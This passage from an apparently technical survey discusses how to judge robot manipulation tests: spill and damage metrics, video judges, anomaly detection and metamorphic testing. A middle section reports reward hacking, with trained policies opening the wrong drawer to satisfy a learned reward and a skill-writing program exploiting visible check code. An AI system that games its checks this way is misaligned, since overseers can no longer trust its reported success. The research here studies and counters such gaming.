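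The OopsieVerse evaluation is good evidence that the damage score can separate careful demonstrations from careless ones, but much weaker evidence that it predicts breakage accurately. A simple rule against toppling bottles or wetting the laptop might have selected similar demonstrations. A direct test would squeeze and drop real eggs and cups with measured forces, repeat the same actions in simulation, and count the false alarms and misses. The evaluation doesn't include this comparison.

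Until someone does this, a search can use the health score to choose which runs to review but not to estimate how often a robot would break things. The search should also save the forces and impulses behind each score so that the tester can rescore old runs if a threshold is wrong.

### Counting spilled particles

DamageSim's fluid formula measures harm to objects that get wet, so it can miss an ordinary spill. The published fluid parameters cover only the robot, a camera and a laptop, so if half the water in a cup lands on the kitchen floor, no object loses health.

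Peng and colleagues test for the spill itself. In 26 of their tasks, the robot carries a filled container, and a spill occurs when more than 15 per cent of the liquid has left it:

(particles at the start − particles still inside) ÷ particles at the start > 0.15

This rule would detect a spill of half a cup, but a cup holding 300 millilitres could lose 45 millilitres, about three tablespoons, without breaking it. Most people would want to know about a spill that size. A separate rule limits the container's tilt to 15 degrees, which should catch some smaller spills and some near misses, but not water that sloshes out of a level cup.

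The share of particles lost doesn't depend much on particle size, so the 15 per cent limit can stay the same when a developer changes the size. DamageSim's count is harder to reuse. If a developer halves the particles' diameter, about four times as many touch the same wet area of a laptop, and the fluid threshold is then far too low.

A pouring task needs a different formula, because the water is supposed to leave the jug. The oracle can count the particles that are in neither the jug nor the cup:

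share spilled = (particles at the start − particles in the jug − particles in the cup) ÷ particles at the start

A spill detector has to wait for the liquid to settle, or it will count the stream between the jug and the cup as a spill.

Experiments have shown very little about how accurate the 15 per cent rule is. The liquid tasks, which account for 2,730 of those simulated rollouts, belong to the clutter family, in which the monitor reported no violations. The rule therefore raised no false alarms, but nobody has shown that it would catch a spill caused by one of these policies.

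### Spills and breakage on a real robot

Particle counts are not available in a real kitchen, so in both projects people judged the physical tests by watching the robot. Neither paper gives an error rate for these human judgments. An automatic oracle can use four main sources of evidence, and each misses something different.

A camera can show a puddle if the water stands out from the surface. Testers can make the water more visible by colouring it or putting absorbent paper under the cup. A chip or hairline crack is harder to see, especially if it faces away from the camera, and video judges are already weak when a verdict depends on contact. Close-ups of the cup from several sides before and after each run would probably help more than extra video of the arm.

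A microphone can pick up a glass breaking behind the robot, where no camera is pointing. Audio helped REFLECT explain real failures, but REFLECT's evaluation covered many kinds of failure, so it doesn't provide an error rate for breakage. Sound is less useful for spills, since water running down the side of a cup makes almost no noise.

A cup that loses 150 millilitres of water becomes 150 grams lighter, which a kitchen scale can easily measure. In the pouring test by Balaji and colleagues, success required at least 10 millilitres in the cup, or about 10 grams. A scale under the cup can measure that too, but a robot arm that estimates weight from its joint torques may not be precise enough. Weighing shows how much water is missing but not whether it landed on the floor or on a laptop. It also can't detect a crack unless a piece has come off.

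Fingertip sensors can measure how hard a robot grips an egg. NVIDIA designed Isaac Sim's contact sensor to give readings like those of a simple pressure pad, so a tester could try a force limit in simulation and then apply it to a real gripper. Fingertip sensors may miss a collision between a held cup and a shelf, because the shelf hits a different part of the cup. A force sensor in the wrist is more likely to detect it. With either sensor, the tester still has to find out how much force the object can withstand.

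For a few dozen physical runs, the most reliable method is probably to weigh the cup and inspect it by hand after each one. This takes longer than watching a video, but it also provides the labels needed to measure the error rate of an automatic oracle.

### Cloth and other soft objects

With cloth, deformation is usually the goal. A folded towel has no single position and orientation to compare with a target, so the oracle has to measure its shape.

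Coverage is a simple measure of how well a towel has been spread out. It is the area the towel covers, seen from above, divided by its area when flat. A towel of 40 by 60 centimetres has an area of 2,400 square centimetres, so if it covers 1,800, its coverage is 75 per cent. Coverage gives a search a graded score that a camera can measure on a real table.

For folding, the oracle can compare the towel's outline with the outline of a correct fold:

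overlap score = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside at least one of them

The same towel should cover 1,200 square centimetres when folded in half. If it covers 1,260, of which 1,080 are in the right place, the actual and target outlines together cover 1,380, so the score is 1,080 ÷ 1,380, or 0.78. The tester has to decide whether that is good enough. A towel with a crumpled lower layer can also get a high score, because the outline doesn't show what is underneath.

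In simulation, the oracle can compare every point of the cloth with its target position, including points in hidden layers. But this may reject good results. If a plain towel is turned around before folding, the fold is just as good, but every point ends up in a different place. The oracle should therefore compare the result with each equivalent fold and use the best match.

Video judges have not solved this problem. AutoEval's judge greatly overcounted one policy's successful folds, and Robometer detected failures least reliably on the towel-folding task.

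Soft objects that should keep their shape need a different test. A sponge flattens in the gripper and recovers, but a paper cup may stay crushed, so the oracle should compare the object's shape before the grasp with its shape after release, when any remaining change is likely to be damage. If the simulator's soft bodies always spring back, this test would pass every crushed cup, and the tester would have to use a force limit instead.

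## When search exploits errors in its own oracle

Many oracle errors recur whenever the search repeats a scene, because something in the scene or the simulator causes them. For example, an oracle may pass crushed paper cups every time because they spring back in simulation. A search for reported failures therefore moves towards scenes in which the policy fails and scenes that the oracle always misjudges as failures.

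### Why a better search does not help

Suppose a search can choose among 10,000 scenes. The policy fails in 100 of them, or 1 per cent. In another 300 the policy succeeds, but the judge always reports a failure, perhaps because the lamp throws a shadow that looks like a puddle. The judge is right about all the others. A perfect search for reported failures finds all 400 scenes, and the share of real failures among them is:

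100 ÷ (100 + 300) = 25 per cent

If the search finds these scenes in random order, the expected share of real failures among its reports is 25 per cent, whether it stops after ten reports or after 400. The search is still useful, because 400 random scenes would contain only about four real failures. But the tester has to separate the 100 real failures from the 300 false alarms, and this gets harder as the policy improves. If developers fix 90 of the 100 failures and keep the same judge, only 10 of the 310 reports (3 per cent) will be real failures.

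Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts reduces only random errors. If a judge wrongly fails 10 per cent of successes at random, a majority vote over five independent verdicts wrongly fails less than 1 per cent of them. Voting does not help in the 300 shadow scenes, where all five verdicts are wrong.

Rewording the instruction can expose some errors that repetition can't, because a verdict that changes with the wording is unreliable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) investigates this instability in vision-language models used as reward functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that specialised robot reward models were much more stable under paraphrase than GPT-5.1. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, since the shadow looks like a puddle however the tester words the instruction.

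### False alarms and misses

The search moves toward scenes where the oracle reports a false failure and away from scenes where it misses a real one. If the search also trains a model to predict failures, as Kanwal and colleagues' search does, these misses can lead the model to predict that a whole region is safe.

Each kind of oracle has errors that a search could exploit:

| Oracle | False alarms that attract the search | Misses that hide failures |
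|---|---|---|
| State check | Objects that start out overlapping, so the physics engine throws them apart | An unstable contact that holds up an object which should have fallen |
| Temporal logic monitor | Flickering contact readings that look like a lost grasp | A knock too brief to count as contact |
| STL robustness | A smoothed score that turns negative during a long, safe run | A badly scaled margin that masks the others |
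| Video judge | An arm that blocks the view of the finished task | A camera angle from which a cup held above the shelf seems to stand on it |

With ordinary STL robustness, bad scaling wastes runs and hides failures, but it doesn't create false ones because the sign of the score is still correct. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues can therefore safely count any negative score as a violation. The log-sum-exponential version is riskier. If the margin is m at each of N time steps, its score is:

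m − ln(N)/k

In the earlier example of a cup held at 27 degrees, with k = 10, lengthening the run from 100 to 500 steps would lower the score from −0.36 to −0.52. A search could lower the score just by finding scenes in which the robot takes longer, even if the cup never gets closer to spilling.

A state check can also report the simulated scene correctly when the simulator's physics is wrong. Song and colleagues describe an earlier study, SimuGuard, that traced faulty contacts in the RoboTwin benchmark to one constant in the physics engine. Success on container tasks rose after a repair. A search run before the repair would have counted some failures caused by the faulty contacts as weaknesses of the policy.

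### Evidence from policies trained on learned rewards

The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the optimiser changes the policy instead of the scene. Training favours runs that the judge scores as successes, so it exploits missed failures, whereas a failure search exploits false alarms.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was the success probability from Robometer, a video model by Liang and colleagues. In a wrong-object failure, the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and didn't complete the task. As a control, the team repeated the training using the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They then tested policies on 512 simulated scenes and ran some of them on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward.

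| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong object, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another video model | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Both video models made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, and the simulator's measure had little effect on that error. A team that checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's overall AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.85, but most failures were runs that made little progress, which are easy to recognise. Its AUROC for telling successes from wrong-object failures was 0.54, close to chance.

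Selection alone can have the same effect. In a related experiment with 20,992 runs, wrong-object failures made up 17 per cent of all runs but 13 of the 16 runs that Robometer scored highest.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for idealised training, which penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour:

new share of an outcome = old share × (average of e^(score/β) for that outcome) ÷ (average of e^(score/β) for all runs)

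A smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it could replace. On the drawer task, the averages were 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all runs, so both outcomes became more common and low-scoring failures became less common. The team also used the rule to predict which of three arrangements of a stacking task would lead to more wrong-object failures. The share of runs that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement they identified and fell to zero in the other two.

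The formula also illustrates what could happen in a failure search. Take the 10,000 scenes again, and suppose the judge gives a failure score of 0.8 to real failures, 0.9 to the scenes it misreads and 0.1 to everything else:

| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Real failures | Misread scenes | Other scenes | Real share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random sampling) | 1% | 3% | 96% | 25% |
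| 5 | 11% | 56% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 20 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 4% |

A real search doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it can behave similarly if it favours the highest scores. If the scores for real and misread scenes were swapped, the real share would rise to 71 per cent in the last row. Stronger optimisation therefore makes the list worse only if the judge gives misread scenes higher scores than real failures.

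Training can also fail completely. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a general vision-language model as the only reward for a simulated assembly task. Over five training runs the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the part.

*RoboReward* (2026) found similar mistakes on real robots. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, but two out of five to a run in which the robot had opened the drawer as asked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that training a real arm with this model's rewards raised pick-and-place success from 5 to 10 per cent, while RoboReward-8B's rewards raised it to 50 per cent and human rewards to 75 per cent. These results show that a poor judge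 limits the gains from training, but random errors could explain some of the shortfall, as well as exploitation.

Optimisers can exploit hand-written checks too. The survey describes an experiment on 16 RoboDojo tasks whose checks disagreed with their instructions. A program wrote a library of skills for a robot, either with access to the code of each check or knowing only whether each run had passed. The robot passed 51.6 per cent of the original checks when the program had the code and 27.8 per cent when it didn't. When the researchers rescored the same runs with checks that matched the instructions, the robot passed 45.0 per cent with the code and 47.2 per cent without it. The whole advantage of seeing the code came from meeting requirements that weren't in the instructions.

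A judge can also become less reliable without any optimisation against it. In another experiment in the survey, researchers improved a scripted controller using successes verified by the simulator. The judge passed 31 per cent of one type of failure, called a hover, before the improvement and 50 per cent afterwards. The survey's figures imply that hovers fell from about 16 to 2 per cent of runs, so the improvement mostly removed easily detected ones. Miss rates measured on an old policy may therefore underestimate those on its successor.

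### The missing measurement for failure searches

Nobody seems to have measured how much a search for manipulation failures concentrates its oracle's mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes a similar gap for searches over robot programs. A team could measure this easily in simulation by running the same search once with a video judge and once with a carefully audited state check, then having people label samples of the reported failures from early and late in each search.

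In the audit by Song and colleagues, a language model searched for situations that a benchmark's check would misjudge, and visual review rejected about two-thirds of the apparent hits. Some of the rejected hits existed only because the program had placed an object where it could never come to rest, such as below the table top. But this search targeted faulty checks, so its rate of false hits may not apply to a search for policy failures.

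### When a second oracle helps

A tester can keep only the failures that a second oracle also reports. Whether this helps depends on how the second oracle judges the scenes that the first one misreads. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the real failures:

| Share of the 300 misread scenes that the second oracle also fails | Reports left | Real share |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 117 | 77% |
| 25% | 165 | 55% |
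| 50% | 240 | 38% |
| 90% | 360 | 25% |

Even if the two oracles' errors are not fully independent, the second oracle improves the list of failures as long as it flags a smaller share of the successes that the first mistook for failures than of the real failures. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary successes can't establish this, because dim light or a misleading shadow may cause both oracles to misread the same scene. To measure how often the second oracle repeats the first's false alarms, the tester can have people identify some of them and run the second oracle on those scenes.

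A second video model is often a poor check on the first. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both gave high scores to opening the wrong drawer, so neither would have caught the other's error. In FailBench, the detectors' errors overlapped by only 0.28 on average, but a majority vote still helped little. Navasardyan and colleagues also found 59 recordings that 11 of the 13 detectors all misjudged. Given those detectors' error rates, even one such recording would be very unlikely if their mistakes were fully independent.

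Pairing a video judge with a state check is more promising because they use different evidence. A blocked camera doesn't affect the state check, and the judge might detect that the robot stopped above a bell without pressing it, even if the check counts the bell as pressed. But both are still exposed to the simulator's faults. If overlapping objects fly apart, both will correctly report that the cup is on the floor, though a simulation error put it there.

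A second simulator could expose those faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes this approach for driving, with the expectation that test results are more reliable when two simulators agree. The approach may be harder to use for manipulation. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports that one version of GR00T N1.6 was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another. If simulators disagree that much, keeping only the failures that occur in both removes almost every reported failure, and the tester still doesn't know which simulator is closer to reality.

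Requiring agreement also increases misses. In the example above, it discards 10 of the 100 real failures. Reporting a run when either oracle marks it as a failure would reduce misses but add false alarms. A practical compromise is to have people review the runs on which the oracles disagree.

The second oracle should also stay outside the search. If the search maximises a combined score, it will favour scenes that both oracles misjudge. Using the second oracle only to check the final results avoids this, unless the team keeps adjusting the search until that oracle confirms the listed failures.

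### Replaying and re-rendering

Replaying a reported failure with the objects moved by a few millimetres can reveal that a freak contact caused it, since the failure will probably disappear. Replaying won't rule out a false failure caused by a shadow that looks like a puddle, because the shadow hardly changes when the cup moves. In driving simulations, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 per cent of tests gave inconsistent results, and discarded those tests.

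A robot's failure can be real even if it doesn't happen on every attempt. If a policy drops the cup in half its attempts at a scene, a rule that requires three failures in three replays will discard that scene seven times out of eight. It is better to report how often the failure recurs.

For a video judge, the tester can keep the robot's recorded motion and change only the images. In simulation, the tester can render the run again with standard lighting and a clear camera view. The outcome is the same, so if the verdict changes, at least one verdict is wrong. The policy can still run in dim light while the judge receives a well-lit video.

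Luo and colleagues used re-rendering to fix the drawer reward. After each run, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position and gave Robometer the new images. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Training with this reward raised success to 31 per cent, with wrong-object failures at 16 per cent. Scoring a second rendering of the unchanged scene didn't help, so the benefit came from changing the images.

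This fix doesn't suit a search for damage, because it would also set a toppled wine glass upright.

### Limits on scenes

A search can reject impossible scenes before the policy runs. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) describes automatic checks on 8,000 altered scenes. Each scene had to be physically stable, with properly supported objects, a clear enough view and no new unrelated contacts. These checks should reject many scenes with overlapping objects or blocked views. They don't show that a scene looks natural or that a robot could complete the task in it, and the planned human review of feasibility was unfinished.

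Strict limits can also remove real failures. If the search excludes dark kitchens because the judge is unreliable in low light, it will miss any failures the robot has there. When visibility is the only problem, re-rendering the judge's video is a better solution. For physical faults, the tester can reject scenes that start with overlapping objects and flag implausibly large contact forces later in the run. Deleting the flagged runs automatically would be a mistake, because a hard collision can also produce a large force.

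### Reviewing the results

People can find errors that a second oracle would miss because it makes the same ones. To build its set of 520 policy failures, *RoboVerify* (2026) used recorded object and gripper states to propose candidates and had people confirm them.

How often people agree with an evaluator depends on which runs they review. *SceneSmith* (2026) reports that people agreed with an automatic evaluator on 99.7 per cent of 300 verdicts. But 100 of these were on scenes where the robot had not yet moved, and in the rest the two policies succeeded only 16 and 12 per cent of the time. An evaluator that always returned "failure" would presumably have scored about 91 per cent. The scenes also didn't come from a search that favoured the evaluator's failure verdicts, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how reliable the evaluator would be on the top results of such a search.

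A reviewer should therefore check the highest-scoring failures and a random sample of the rest. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen reports are real, the true share is probably between about 17 and 35 per cent. False alarms are also useful, because several with the same cause, such as a shadow, point to a fault that the tester can fix before running the search again.

When reviewers sample the passed runs for misses, they should include some from regions that the search abandoned early. Song and colleagues similarly had annotators check 50 situations that their visual review had rejected. The annotators found no real defects, but with a sample of 50, the review could still have been wrong about as many as 6 or 7 per cent of the rejected situations.

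Reviewing a small sample of runs before the search can warn the tester that the search may exploit the judge's errors. Luo and colleagues recommend running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes and comparing the average score of each type of error with that of the runs it competes with. This took 120 to 512 runs and correctly predicted the effect of training in all nine of their experiments, although they made two of the predictions afterwards. For a failure search, the tester would check whether false alarms score higher than real failures. The method can't warn about errors that don't appear in the sample. If the judge misreads one scene in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of including a misread scene, whereas a long search may find many.

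## Whether a judge can find failures nobody specified

Supporters of video judges argue that a written rule detects only the failures its author foresaw. Suppose a robot puts the cup on the shelf but leaves a knife sticking out over the edge of the counter. Unless a rule covers the knife, the run passes, and a reviewer who checks only a sample of passed runs may never see the problem. A tester can instead ask a vision-language model "what went wrong here?", and its answer might mention the knife, or a vase the robot knocked over on the way.

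The case against asking a judge what went wrong, without giving it a criterion, is that the answer depends on how the tester words the question. The answer may consist mostly of trivial complaints, such as a crooked spoon, and nobody can score it without a list of correct answers. The question also implies that something did go wrong, which may lead the model to invent a problem.

Written rules can also be broader than the argument for video judges implies. A rule that only the objects in the instruction may move would catch the vase even if the rule's author never thought of vases, though it is too strict for some tasks. It wouldn't catch a knife that the robot was supposed to move but put down in a bad place.

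Many video judges have no way to report either problem. For example, Saurabh and colleagues' success prompt allows only the answers "Successful" and "Failure".

### What models notice without a list

Nearly all of the 16 vision-language models tested on FAER (2026), a benchmark of 3,323 long-horizon episodes, tended to miss abnormal events.

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether a model can find failures nobody specified. The researchers planted one to five hazards in a simulated home, such as paper beside a lit stove or kitchen knives on a TV stand within a child's reach. A model moved through the home and reported the hazards it found, without being given the number. A report was correct only if it gave both the right type of hazard and the right objects.

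| Inspector | Planted hazards found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human (50 of the 1,000 tasks) | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 29.9% | 41.4% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 17.8% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on hazard inspection | 37.1% | 58.3% |

Seed-2.0-Pro, which had the best F1 score of the untrained models, found 40 per cent of the objects that someone could trip over. It found only 18 per cent of the child-safety hazards and 11 per cent of the objects likely to fall. A knife sticking out over the edge of a counter resembles the last two types of hazard.

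A real discovery task would be harder in one way, because these models had to sort each hazard into one of five types and so presumably knew what to look for. But they also had to explore, which a judge that receives a finished video doesn't have to do. GPT-5.5 spent 58 per cent of its actions turning on the spot.

Models can also warn too readily. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the name, tested models on 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous at home. The models watched two seconds at a time and answered "Safe" or gave the time of the hazard. Claude Opus 4.1 raised a warning in 94 per cent of the videos, but in 67 per cent the warning came before the robot had visibly started towards the danger. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 75 and 38 per cent. Every video contained a hazard, so a model that always warned would have detected every one.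 The early warnings are the best available sign of how these models would judge a safe run.

The two studies used different models and tasks, but how they questioned the models probably explains part of the contrast. If a model wrongly warns about 5 per cent of clips and its errors are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of giving at least one false warning in a video of ten clips. This supports the objection that the answer depends on the question. The objection about scoring is weaker, because both teams could score the models once they knew where the hazards were.

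### Why unusual is not the same as failed

Another approach is to flag anything that differs from a normal run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* because failures are too varied to list. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. On the simple task of putting a square on a peg, one policy dropped the square early or late, left it tilted in several ways, or never picked it up.

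FAIL-Detect gives each moment of a run a score, which is low when the camera images and the robot's state resemble those in successful runs. It raises an alarm when:

score at time t > threshold at time t

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that limits false alarms. In a simplified version, a tester records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. If another run under the same conditions also succeeds, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20.

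A failure search breaks the condition behind this guarantee, because it deliberately changes the lamp, the camera and the objects. A successful run in a strange scene may get a high score just because the scene is strange. In physical tests by Xu and colleagues, a robot trained only with white and grey towels could still wipe up a spill with a green one. It also sometimes folded a towel that started out crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, although it usually failed. A high score is therefore a good reason to look at a run, but not enough to count it as a failure.

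Failures can also look normal. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each image on its own may resemble one from a successful run. A detector will also learn that brushing against the wine glass is normal if the policy often does it and the tester trains the detector on every run that passes an end-state check.

Some hazards consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a car that detects traffic lights on the road ahead, when the lights are switched off and being carried by another vehicle. The study used a language model to identify such problems from a text description of each scene. A knife at the edge of a counter is a similar hazard, since both objects are normal in a kitchen.

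### Filtering anomalies by meaning

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, combine the two approaches. Their system, FIDeL, works in three steps:

1. It divides the images from a few dozen expert demonstrations into patches, and stores the average appearance of each patch and how much it varies at each moment.
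2. During a new run, it finds the moment in the demonstrations that best matches the current image, so a slow robot doesn't automatically look abnormal. If enough patches differ from the stored ones by more than their thresholds, it flags the image.
3. It sends the flagged image to a vision-language model, together with the matching demonstration image, a description of the task and a heat map of the unusual area. The model decides whether the difference is harmless or a failure.

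The model therefore gets a specific difference to explain and an example of how the scene should look, instead of having to search a whole video for anything that might be wrong.

Rolland and colleagues tested the system on BotFails, their own recordings of a real robot arm doing ten tasks, six of them household tasks. The recordings include harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup. In these recordings, a person steered the arm and made the mistakes on purpose, so the researchers also tested the system on a soldering task in which a learned policy controlled the robot.

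Before any filtering, FIDeL's anomaly score had an AUROC of 0.71 on BotFails and 0.87 on soldering, compared with 0.65 and 0.83 for the best FAIL-Detect score. So even recognising unusual moments was difficult on BotFails, where the tasks are more varied.

The filter greatly reduced false alarms. On the soldering task, when the researchers counted harmless oddities as normal, the share of normal moments that the detector cleared fell by 23 percentage points. With the filter, the system caught 85.8 per cent of failure moments and cleared 74.8 per cent of the others, apparently on the same task. The filter also discarded a few real failures.

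This is good evidence that a system can catch failures nobody listed, but the false-alarm rate is too high for rare failures. If 1 per cent of moments showed a failure, only about 3 per cent of the alarms would be real. FIDeL also needs demonstrations of every task, which aren't available in a search that generates new instructions.

### Comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing, which compares the robot's paths before and after a change, needs neither demonstrations nor a definition of success. Valle and colleagues defined five such comparisons. In some, the path should stay the same, and in the others it should change.

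| Pattern | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory consistency | Replace the verb with a synonym | Nearly the same path |
| Trajectory consistency | Add an irrelevant object away from the target | Nearly the same path |
| Trajectory consistency | Change the brightness of the light | Nearly the same path |
| Trajectory variation | Negate the instruction ("don't pick the apple") | A clearly different path, or no movement |
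| Trajectory variation | Move the target object | A path that changes by a similar amount |

They measured the difference between paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither may turn back, this is the length of the shortest leash that would be long enough. For a moved target, the rule is:

α × distance moved ≤ difference between paths ≤ β × distance moved

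For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, moving an apple by 10 centimetres should change the path by 5 to 20 centimetres.

The experiments covered five VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1. They started from 1,864 runs that had passed the benchmark's check and applied all five changes to each. Adding an irrelevant object usually caused the most violations, including in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at a tolerance of 30 centimetres. Negation also caused many violations, because the robot's path changed too little when the instruction told it not to do the task.

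Two experts then described what had gone wrong in a sample of 192 reported failures. The failures that only the usual check found were mostly unfinished tasks or actions in the wrong order. The path comparisons also revealed collisions, unstable control and needlessly long routes. None of the five rules mentions collisions, so in this sense the method found failures that nobody had specified.

The number of violations is much less informative. At tolerances of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, 77, 48 and 25 per cent of the pairs broke a rule. But the researchers had chosen these tolerances to lie near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the differences in a preliminary analysis, so rates of roughly 80, 50 and 20 per cent were to be expected. They also point out that a violation isn't necessarily a failure to do the task. Running the same scene twice without changes would be a useful control,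 because a policy's path can vary between identical scenes.

Metamorphic testing also misses any failure that happens the same way in both runs. If the robot knocks over a vase each time, the gripper's paths match. Because the method compares only those paths, it can miss a vase that the robot hits with its elbow.

### Turning a report into a rule

A tester could use a judge to suggest types of failure rather than to count failures. Suppose the judge reports that the robot left a knife hanging over the edge of the counter. A person watches the video, agrees that this matters and writes a rule, such as "at the end of the run, every knife the robot has moved must be at least 5 centimetres from the edge". A program then applies the rule to every saved and future run.

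This procedure answers most of the objections to open-ended questions. The judge's wording affects which failure types it suggests, but not how the program counts them. A person can reject a trivial complaint once instead of in every run. Rescoring the old runs shows how many similar cases the judge missed. But the procedure works only if the simulator records the relevant quantity, so a report of a chipped cup can't become an exact rule if simulated cups don't chip.

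Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) tested parts of this procedure in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. A vision-language model explained recorded failures, and a language model grouped the explanations into types. The recordings were the kitchen ones from *REFLECT*, for which experts had already defined eight types. When a language model compared the explanations with the experts', they agreed in 76 per cent of the simulated failures and 57 per cent of the real ones. A single attempt at grouping scored 0.90 on average for coverage of the experts' types, and combining several attempts raised the score to the maximum of 1.0.

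The team then tested whether such types help a model that watches for failures. They ran this test on driving and indoor navigation, for which they had also generated types, but not on manipulation. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Test | Without the types in the prompt | With the types |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, same dataset | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| Driving, different dataset | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| Indoor navigation, familiar conditions | 67.4 | 77.2 |
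| Indoor navigation, different building | 40.5 | 50.0 |

These gains suggest that a judge works better when it is given failure types to look for, which is a reason to reuse discovered types. But every recording the team analysed was already a known failure, and the kitchen recordings came with the time of the failure. The system therefore had to explain failures but did not have to detect them. Nobody reviewed the types before use, and the team put them in a prompt instead of turning them into written rules.

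Song and colleagues' audit of benchmark checks covers the later steps, from human confirmation to rescoring old runs. But the model in that audit suggested defects based on the instructions and the code, not on observing a robot. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure, from an open-ended report on a robot video to a rule that a person has approved.

### How to test discovery

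A suitable test would use runs that all reach the goal, so the usual check passes every one. Half would contain a planted failure, such as a toppled vase, and the judge's prompt would not mention any of the planted failure types. The other half would include harmless oddities, such as a robot that needs two tries to open a door, because a judge that reports everything unusual should lose points.

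The person who chooses the failures should not also write the judge's prompt. Injury statistics and safety standards are good sources of ideas for failures. Pu and colleagues used US hospital reports, and *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes 91 hazardous household scenes based on safety standards and home-insurance surveys.

A person, rather than a model, should check that each planted failure is visible. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do this, and it rejected 2,462 of 3,042 candidate hazards as unclear or unconvincing. A person found no errors in a sample of the hazards it accepted, but GPT-5.5 may have rejected hazards that a person would recognise and it could not. Removing those would make the test too easy for models.

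Suppose the test has 200 runs, 100 of them with one planted failure each. The judge finds 60 of the planted failures and makes 90 other reports. Reviewers decide that 15 of the 90 describe real problems that nobody had planted. The results are:

recall = 60 ÷ 100 = 60 per cent

false reports per run = (90 − 15) ÷ 200 = 0.375

At that rate, a search with 3,200 runs would produce 1,200 false reports. The 15 extra problems should be counted separately, since they are the discoveries the tester was hoping for. With 100 planted failures, the margin of error on the recall is about ±10 percentage points.

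The tester should then repeat the test with direct questions, such as "did anything fall over?", on both halves of the runs. If recall rises from 60 to 90 per cent without many more false reports, the judge can detect most of the failures but doesn't report them unless asked, and a better prompt may help. If recall stays at 60 per cent, the judge probably needs more frames or a better camera angle. The tester should also run broad written rules, such as a limit on how far other objects may move, on the same recordings, because the judge is worth adding only if it finds failures that those rules miss.

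*SAFE* (2025) tests failure detectors for VLAs on tasks that were absent from the detectors' training, including three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10. This measures whether a detector works on new tasks, but not whether it can find new types of failure, because a robot can fail at a new task in a familiar way, such as missing a grasp.
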